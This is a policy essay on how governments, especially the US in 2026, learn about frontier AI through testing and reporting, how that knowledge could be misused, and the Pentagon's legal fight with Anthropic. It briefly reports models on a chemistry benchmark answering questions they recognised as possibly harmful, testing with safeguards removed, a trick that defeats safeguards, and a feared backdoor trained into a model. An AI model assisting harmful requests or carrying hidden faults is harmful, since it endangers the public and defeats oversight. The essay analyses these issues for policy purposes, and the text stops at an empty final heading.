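# How governments could misuse privileged information about frontier AI

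## What governments learn about frontier AI and how they learn it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them. Since 2024, some of these companies have let government specialists examine new models before public release, and several governments also collect documents and incident reports. Government visibility is everything a state can learn in these ways. Much of it is privileged information, meaning non-public knowledge that a government holds because of its oversight role. Officials can use this knowledge to protect the public, but they could also use it to pressure a company, reward a friendly one or attack an opponent. That possibility has become more pressing in the United States, where federal involvement with frontier models deepened sharply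 in 2026.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text, code and other data through a network of computations on specialised chips. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that determines how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and remove its protections. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Many Chinese developers publish theirs, which makes the models "open-weight".

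Safeguards restrict access to a model's dangerous abilities through training that makes it refuse certain requests, filters that scan conversations, and monitoring of accounts. The abilities remain, so a test of the public version can understate what the model can do.

In pre-release testing, evaluators try to establish those abilities by giving the model questions or tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and scoring the results. They often want to know how much "uplift" the model gives, meaning help beyond what the user already knew. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with the US government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models, which generally answered half correctly, while the best answered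 about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. Scale withheld the questions because models score artificially well on tests they have already seen. Some secrecy is therefore part of sound testing, though it may also conceal other things.

### Why governments want to know

A model that can exploit software flaws or guide a novice towards a chemical weapon is dangerous from the day of its release, and hospitals and banks need time before then to patch their software. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), officials want to understand the security implications before models reach the market. They have other reasons too. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce said its testing office would look for threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad" and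 would also enhance American innovation. The military and the intelligence agencies want to use the models themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The government is thus the industry's examiner, customer and promoter, and with purposes this broad it can be hard to tell when a later use of the information has gone beyond them.

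### The American testing agreements

The US government's main civilian channel for learning about frontier AI is a small office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it is still better known as CAISI.

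The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and that the institute would suggest safety improvements in return. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out that these memoranda were not legally binding on the companies.

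The programme grew on 5 May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined and CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators, unlike ordinary customers, can see what the model would do if someone got past its protections. This knowledge can spread beyond the standards agency, because specialists from across government may take part in the tests and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow for work in classified settings.

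Outsiders see little of this. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, about a week after the June executive order, administration officials told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the same reports in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. Any halt was at most partial, because NIST has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, and posted about its August successor, GLM-5.3. But publishing findings about a Chinese rival does not hurt American developers, and it is less clear how much CAISI will publish about models from the companies that cooperate with it.

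### Executive Order 14409

An order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 opened a second channel, to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA director decides which models cross the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

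Developers who volunteer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", the organisations that may use a powerful model before its general release. They also work with the government to choose those partners. Because the 30 days end when the partners get access, the government may have the model well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to Tillipman.

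The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models, so developers can withhold early access. But as Tillipman observes, nothing in the text makes the NSA director's designation depend on a request from the developer, and the government can assess any model whether or not its developer volunteers it. Once a model is on sale, an agency can buy access. A developer's cooperation gives the government more time with the model, and perhaps a version with fewer safeguards.

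A separate provision concerns flaws in ordinary software, which advanced models have become good at finding. The Treasury, together with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, must run a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find and distribute patches. Until the flaws are patched, anyone with a list of them could use it to break into the affected systems. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering such data and sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of staged attacks on their models, which would give the government much more information than cyber scores alone.

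In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treated the order as current policy and objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation also found no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The detailed framework might supply some of this, but the White House has not released it since finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

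Two new arrangements in the autumn changed who talks to whom more than what companies must disclose. In September, five chief executives and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by committees of each company's board. The auditors' reports would go to those committees, and the article mentions no duty to pass them to the government. Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal dealings with developers. It reports directly to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its four leaders include the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon technology official, according to *Trump Announces ‘Super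 Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (Open Magazine, 2026).

### The duty that Washington dropped

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, imposed testing and reporting requirements on American AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. Companies training models above a very high computing threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, the ownership and protection of their models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Biden's order was in some respects broader than the 2026 order because it was mandatory and covered computing resources and the security of weights. Federal bills to require pre-release testing were still proposals when the Congressional Research Service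 surveyed them in July 2026, and as of December the federal channels remain formally voluntary.

### Britain, the European Union, California and China

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also depends on developers' consent. It tests models before and after release and has run joint evaluations with its American counterpart, but it has no statutory power to demand a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September 2026 that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. For Anthropic, this was the second such refusal within a month.

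The European Union relies on its AI Act, which places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. It must also test the model, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation on matters such as architecture, training data and computing used, which the Commission's AI Office can request. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and request access to the source code. On paper, this is a stronger right of inspection than any in American federal law.

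California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of each company's assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them to customers. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Congress could still override such laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 that would temporarily displace certain state AI rules.

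China requires companies to register many AI services before offering them. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot or similar service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The filing covers the sources of training data, the company's safety tests and the keywords it blocks. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their filings. Political content is a main focus of these checks, so the state learns a good deal about how a model handles forbidden subjects. The measures do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally.

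### Seven kinds of information

Governments get very different kinds of information through these channels. A government may know a model's test scores but nothing about its developer's customers. The table shows who holds each kind of information as of December 2026.

| Kind | What it can reveal | Who holds it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Skill at hacking, biology or chemistry, with and without safeguards | Developers; CAISI; the NSA for classified cyber tests; the UK institute; the EU's AI Office | Partly. Developers publish summaries, and CAISI publishes some assessments; classified scores stay secret |
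| Access to the model | How an unreleased model behaves in an official's own hands | Developers; CAISI and other agencies that join its tests; agencies taking part under the June order | No, until release |
| Weights | The model itself, in a form that others can copy and alter | Developers; neither the CAISI announcements nor the order mentions a handover | Only for open-weight models |
| Security flaws | Ways around a model's safeguards; holes in other software that models find | Developers; CAISI; the clearinghouse that the Treasury leads | Usually not before a fix exists |
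| Computing resources | How much computing a training run took, and where the chips are | Developers and cloud companies; the EU's AI Office for training; no general federal reporting duty in the US | Partly, through company statements and outside estimates |
| Future plans | Which models are coming, how capable they are, and when | Developers; US agencies that see models early; the EU's AI Office through advance notices | Rarely |
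| Customers | Who uses a model, and who gets it first | Developers; US agencies that help choose trusted partners or buy models themselves | Some names; no published US criteria for trusted partners |

The US government's advantage is early, hands-on knowledge of what a model can do, especially in hacking. The EU has the stronger legal claim to documents about how developers built their models. The weights and full customer lists remain mostly with the companies, and a government would need some power other than the testing programmes to obtain them.

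## How privileged information becomes power, and when its use is misuse

The case against government visibility rests on four premises: that testing and reporting give a government knowledge it would otherwise lack, that this knowledge makes some kinds of abuse easier or more rewarding, that some officials would take the opportunity, and that courts, legislators and the press would not reliably stop them. If all four are true, each new way for a government to get information from a frontier developer adds to the danger of misuse. Misuse here means using privileged information for coercion, seizure, favouritism or repression that the purpose of collecting it does not justify.

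### The premises and their weak points

Governments may learn things about frontier models that never become public, such as results from a version without safeguards or details of a model that its developer keeps for internal use. They may not learn much else that they could not find out anyway, because secrets about frontier models rarely last. Employees talk to reporters, and an early look at a model loses most of its value once the model is on sale.

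The idea that knowledge makes abuse easier is an old one. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott called a society "legible" when officials can identify, count and monitor its people and property, and wrote that "Legibility is a condition of manipulation." A state cannot vaccinate, tax or conscript people until it can find them, and the more ambitious its plans, the more its officials need to know. The same records can serve kind or cruel ends. In a later essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott pointed out that paying disability benefits and watching political enemies both require this kind of information. One of the cruel examples in *Seeing Like a State* is Ireland after Cromwell's conquest, where William Petty directed a complete survey of land, buildings, people and cattle that helped the English plunder the country.

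But ignorant governments can be brutal too. Scott recounts how tsarist officials during the First World War requisitioned grain and draft animals without knowing what a reasonable levy would be, ruining some farmers while others managed to hoard. Replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), the economist Brad DeLong agreed that a state with a clear view of society cannot protect people from its own "fits of ideological terror", but argued that a state without one cannot protect them from bandits and local bosses. In AI, a government that cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one may restrict both, or fail to notice what a powerful company is doing. The premise therefore holds best in a narrower form, that privileged information is most useful to an official who wants to single out one company, choose the moment to act, or defend a decision with a classified finding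 that outsiders cannot check.

Most of the people who see test results are technical staff with little to gain from punishing a company, and an agency that abused its access would soon find developers less willing to grant it. But the people who collect information may not be the ones who later use it. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the voluntary approach of the June 2026 executive order, but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a review built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". Future officials might use it to pressure developers over lawful content or to draw them into surveillance beyond what statutes allow. Stout cited two precedents from the 1990s: the Clipper Chip, a government proposal for encryption hardware that let the authorities read messages, and export controls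 on encryption. These are better evidence that security rules can burden innovation and protect established firms than that officials exploit what they learn from companies.

A government strong enough to enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate what people earn from them. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that thriving markets therefore need institutions that credibly commit the state to honour economic and political rights, and gave federalism much of the credit for protecting markets in England and the United States. An optimist can reply to the fourth premise that the United States still has such institutions to check its officials, including independent courts, a separately elected Congress, and states with powers of their own. But these checks work best on actions that people can see. A judge can review a written ban much more easily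 than a remark to a chief executive from an official who has read the company's test results.

The argument needs every premise to hold, so modest doubts about each one compound. For example, if there is a one in five chance that some official will want to misuse a piece of information, and a one in four chance that nobody stops them, the chance of misuse is 5 percent. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage the misuse would do and what the public would lose if the government knew nothing.

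### Did the information make the difference?

A government may hold privileged information about a company and harm that company without the information being the cause. The counterfactual test is whether the government could have done the same thing without the information. For example, an official who can cancel a contract or ban an export may be able to ruin a business without seeing a test score.

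Scott's history of land surveys is a reminder that a state may use power it already has to get information. Detailed property maps came earliest where a strong state faced a weak society. Napoleonic France had them well before England, where lawyers long resisted them as a threat to their local income, and conquering powers often mapped their colonies before they mapped themselves.

The answer to the test is often a matter of degree. If officials break into a network through a flaw that only a developer's confidential report described, the information made the attack possible. If they would have investigated a company anyway but knew from its filings where to look, the information made the investigation easier. Even when officials have already made up their minds and want only a respectable reason, a secret test result makes their decision easier to defend in court or on television. The order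 of events is often the best available evidence, because a threat made before the testing cannot have depended on its results.

It also helps to distinguish knowledge about a model from legal authority over it and direct access to it. Suppose a model is exceptionally good at finding holes in software. An official who has read its scores can leak them, brief a competitor or time an announcement to hurt the company, but cannot stop the release. Another official, with legal power over releases, can stop it without any privileged information. A third, with a working copy, can use the model to attack a dissident's phone without seeing the scores or having any authority over the company. Confidentiality rules can restrain the leak, a court can overturn an unlawful ban, and logs or technical locks can restrict what someone does with a working copy, but each of these safeguards does little against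 the other two abuses.

Engineers may be able to build part of this separation into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a training run used, and that might let outsiders evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. A government could then learn about a model without possessing it. But the paper also covers chips that operate only while they hold a valid licence, and whoever issues those licences can switch off a data centre as well as monitor it. The paper acknowledges that careless designs could extend surveillance, and calls for rules on who may see the information and how they may act on it.

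### Why a company might keep quiet

Privileged information can do damage before anyone misuses it, because developers anticipate misuse and act accordingly. Economists have studied this behaviour for decades, mostly in mines, factories and planned economies.

One version is the hold-up problem. A company makes an investment that is worth little anywhere else, and its partner demands better terms, knowing that the company cannot walk away. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described a political form of this, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a multinational company has more bargaining power while it is still choosing where to invest. Once it has dug a mine, for example, it cannot move it, and the host government can raise taxes, add conditions or take over the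 whole operation. The temptation grows if profits are much higher than either side expected. The wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s fitted the theory well, although companies could sometimes protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies inside Chile, got nothing.

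Privileged information plays a small part here, because a mine is visible to everyone. It matters most when it shows that the investment is worth more than the government had thought.

Manufacturing companies fared better than mining companies. Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of American firms in 49 countries and found no built-in tendency for their bargains with governments to decay. Eden and colleagues give the likely reasons: factories are easier to move, technical knowledge is hard to copy, and a company that keeps supplying new technology keeps the government dependent on it. A frontier developer resembles both kinds of business. Like mines, its data centres are hard to move, but its current model will soon be out of date, and a government that seizes that model may not get the next one. This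 protects the developer as long as its researchers keep working and the government cannot replace them.

Another version is the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, observed that economic planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance, so an enterprise that does well today can expect a harder target tomorrow. According to Scott, Soviet collective farms pleaded that every grain quota was impossible, because meeting one only raised the next.

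Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, worked out the logic for a regulator and a firm that deal with each other twice. The firm's cost in each round is

c = β − e

where β measures how expensive the firm is by nature and e is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. The firm knows β, while the regulator sees only the final cost, c. If a firm reveals in round one that it is naturally cheap, the regulator will pay it just enough in round two to keep it working, which leaves no profit. So the firm does better to pass itself off as slightly less efficient than it is. The pretence costs it almost nothing in round one and preserves a real profit in round two. Laffont and Tirole proved that, with a continuous range of possible firms, no payment scheme in the first round can get every firm to reveal exactly what it is.

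A company might hide good news even from an honest regulator that only wants to save public money. For example, if an AI developer shows that it can complete a safety test in two weeks, officials may make that next year's deadline. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence that it fears misuse.

The result depends on the regulator being unable to promise not to use what it learns. Laffont and Tirole thought this realistic, partly because one administration cannot bind the next. When they assumed the regulator could make that promise, its best policy was to offer the same terms in both rounds and ignore what it learned in the first. This is an argument that governments would serve their own interests by adopting a use limitation, a rule that information collected for one purpose may not be used for another.

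Competition can also help. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which workers held back when employers could respond to good results by raising output requirements or cutting pay. The effect nearly vanished when there was competition in the labour market. An American AI company has less choice, because it can sell to other customers but cannot easily move to another government's jurisdiction.

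### A small model of disclosure

An illustrative model shows how sensitive voluntary sharing may be. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give the government an early look at a model. Let B be the benefit to the developer, such as expert advice on security or a better chance of a contract. Let L be its loss if the government misuses the information, and q the chance that this happens. If silence costs nothing, the developer shares when

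B > qL

If B = 10 and L = 200, in millions of dollars, the developer shares as long as q is below 10/200, or 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that L is much larger than B, since help with testing is worth far less to a company than the release of its main product. A small rise in distrust can then end the cooperation. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of a willing official and a one-in-four chance of failed checks gave a q of exactly 5 percent. If the checks fail one time in three instead, q rises to nearly 7 percent and the developer stops sharing.

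Strictly, q should be the chance of loss that disclosure adds, so the developer's own calculation includes the counterfactual test. Suppose a company thinks it has an 8 percent chance of suffering the loss if it shares and a 6 percent chance if it does not, because the government has other ways to hurt it. Sharing then adds 2 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of 4, and the company should still share.

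Now let the government penalise silence. The penalty, P, might be a fine or the loss of a contract. The developer shares when

B + P > qL

and with P = 30, the threshold rises from 5 percent to 20 percent.

| Chance of misuse (q) | Expected loss (qL) | Net result of sharing | Shares if silence is free? | Shares if silence costs 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | +6 | Yes | Yes |
| 8% | 16 | −6 | No | Yes |
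| 15% | 30 | −20 | No | Yes |
| 25% | 50 | −40 | No | No |

The penalty makes companies share information they would otherwise withhold, which may be well worth doing if the model could help someone attack a hospital. But it does not make misuse less likely. At 15 percent, the developer still faces an expected loss of 30 and shares only because withholding would be worse. Because more companies share, officials also have more information to abuse, and they can impose the penalty itself selectively.

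A government also can't punish silence it does not notice. If it catches one silent company in three, a penalty of 30 becomes an expected penalty of only 10, and the threshold falls from 20 percent to 10. Forms are also easier to compel than candour, since a developer can file every form on time and never run the test whose result it would have to report. If a government instead reduced q from 8 percent to 4, perhaps with a use limitation that companies believed, it would get the same early look without a penalty, and the expected loss would be 8 instead of 16.

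Companies will also differ in their estimates of q. If an ally of the administration puts it at 1 percent and a critic puts it at 10 percent, only the ally will volunteer information. Officials would then know least about the companies they trust least, which is a bad basis for safety policy even if nobody has done anything wrong yet.

There is some evidence that fear of the state reduces openness. Durnev and Guriev (2008), in *The Resource Curse*, reasoned that governments are more tempted to seize profits in natural resource industries when prices are high, and that exposed companies protect themselves by disclosing less. A later version, *Resource Curse*, covers more than 16,000 firms in 84 countries. It found that companies prone to expropriation were less transparent where property rights were insecure, and that the secrecy hurt their growth. This supports the direction of the model,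 but it doesn't establish the threshold at which an American AI company would decide not to report a dangerous capability.

### What counts as misuse

A company may lose a lot of money because testers found something alarming in its model, and that can mean the testing worked. The government's action is misuse if officials used the information for something that their stated reason for collecting it would not justify. A reason as broad as "national security" would justify almost anything, so this standard is useful only if officials commit to a narrower one before they see the results.

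Two further checks help outsiders judge whether the stated purpose is the real one. The first is whether officials would treat another company with the same results the same way. The second is whether someone outside their chain of command can examine the evidence and reverse the decision. If no one can, the decision may still be proper, but the public has to trust that it is.

The counterfactual test still applies. If a president punishes a critic with powers the government already had, and officials cite a test result as a pretext they did not need, that is misuse, but ending the testing would not have prevented it. Misuse counts as a harm of government visibility only if privileged information made it possible, easier or more attractive.

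Blocking a dangerous model is the easiest of the hard cases to judge. Suppose that testers remove the safeguards from an unreleased model and find that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the government forbids the release. This is coercion, but it is not misuse, because officials collected the information to prevent this kind of harm. It would become misuse if they offered to lift the ban once the company softened its chatbot's answers about the president, or kept the ban in place after a new test showed that the company had fixed the problem. If a rival's model with the same score went on sale, officials would need to explain why they had blocked only one of them. The developer also needs a way to contest the finding, and if the scores are classified, a judge or outside expert with a security clearance may have to examine them on its behalf. Whether a ban is lawful is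 a separate question, since a ban that serves a good purpose may still exceed the government's legal authority, and officials may use a lawful ban to pursue a grudge.

It is less clear whether a government misuses privileged information when it buys a model it has tested. Suppose an agency finds that an unreleased model is excellent at defending networks, and the government orders it for its own. If officials said beforehand that testing might lead to purchases, and let competitors take the same tests, there is little to object to. But testing also reveals a model's weaknesses and planned release date, which the government can use to negotiate a lower price. A well-informed low offer saves taxpayers money and is not coercion, but it is coercion to hint that the safety review will go faster if the developer lowers its price. Given the ratchet effect, we should expect even an honest low offer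 to make the next developer show the government less. Keeping testers apart from purchasing staff would reduce both problems, though the government would sometimes pay more.

In the last case, officials warn one firm but not its rival. While testing company A's model, they discover a trick that defeats its safeguards, and they suspect that it works on company B's model too. They tell only A. They may have a good reason, such as being unable to describe the trick without exposing A's trade secrets, though they could still tell B what to look for without revealing how A's system works. They may instead leave B out because it never agreed to be tested and they regard warnings as a benefit for companies that did. That penalises B for not agreeing, and puts its customers at risk even though they had no say in the matter. If officials leave B out because its chief executive gave money to a rival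 political party, that is favouritism. These cases look identical from the outside, and B cannot complain about a warning it does not know exists. To tell them apart, an independent reviewer would need a record of which companies officials warned, when, and why they left the others out.

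## Punishing and pressuring developers

A government that refuses to buy an AI model because it dislikes the terms is acting like any other customer. It may set deadlines and walk away, even if the developer loses a lot of money. It becomes coercive when it threatens something no ordinary customer could do, such as labelling the company a danger to the country or forbidding other businesses to deal with it. In 2026 the Pentagon did both to Anthropic. The resulting lawsuits left an unusually detailed record of how officials pressured the company and what they knew at the time.

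### The demand and the two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

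In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon answered that the military decides how to fight, within the law. The two sides were still bargaining in January 2026, when the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand did not single Anthropic out.

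### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

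Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

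Afterwards, on 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, signed a four-page memorandum explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence was supposed to make that assessment. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

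### The government's case

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not contest this.

The government's fallback argument was that a supplier opposed to the Pentagon's plans might train hidden faults into its next model, and that testers might miss them. At a hearing on 30 July, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Justice Department lawyers explained this concern by describing AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque". They also relied on Michael's account of a December meeting, at which Anthropic had allegedly said that officials would have to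 call it in real time to get an exception to a red line. They also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

The Pentagon has a serious interest in not needing a supplier's permission during a battle. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the August judgment gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But that uncertainty is mainly a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. It does little to explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude, and nothing to explain why a defence contractor should not use it for unrelated work. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any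 other "black box" model. It said the difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, partly, according to the memorandum, because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the first law. Lin noted that the government had never before applied that designation to a domestic company.

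In her August judgment, Lin went further and ruled that the three measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. They also denied the company due process, because officials gave it no warning or chance to respond. The designation did not meet the terms of the first law, which Congress wrote to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging military systems. Lin read that law as covering covert attacks, not open disagreement about a contract. She also found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext, including Michael's email and the earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

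The email is the stronger evidence. A government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and its dependence may make it fear that supplier more. It is harder to see why officials would hurry to sign a new contract with a company they believed might poison its software.

The case over the second designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the designation while they heard the case. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, and sided with the government.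 Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the designation.

On 25 September the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude's continued use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts therefore disagree about constitutional questions as well as the wording of two statutes.

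On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. The petition was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against the March injunction in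 California, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The table sets out the measures in rough order of how far they go beyond a customer's ordinary powers.

| Measure | Could an ordinary customer do this? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to buy Claude for the Pentagon | Yes | Both courts leave the Pentagon free to do so |
| Excluding Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them, as a security risk | Partly. A customer can set terms for its suppliers but cannot attach an official label | Unlawful under the first law (Lin); upheld under the 2018 Act (D.C. Circuit), with a rehearing request pending |
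| Ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Partly. A head office can instruct its subsidiaries, but companies have a legal right to compete for federal work | Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation |
| Barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic | No | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | No | Hegseth raised this as a threat; neither court had to rule on it |

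So far the courts have stopped the measures that reached furthest outside the Pentagon's own purchasing, but the surviving designation keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. The measures also did temporary harm. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company.

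### What the law says about informal pressure

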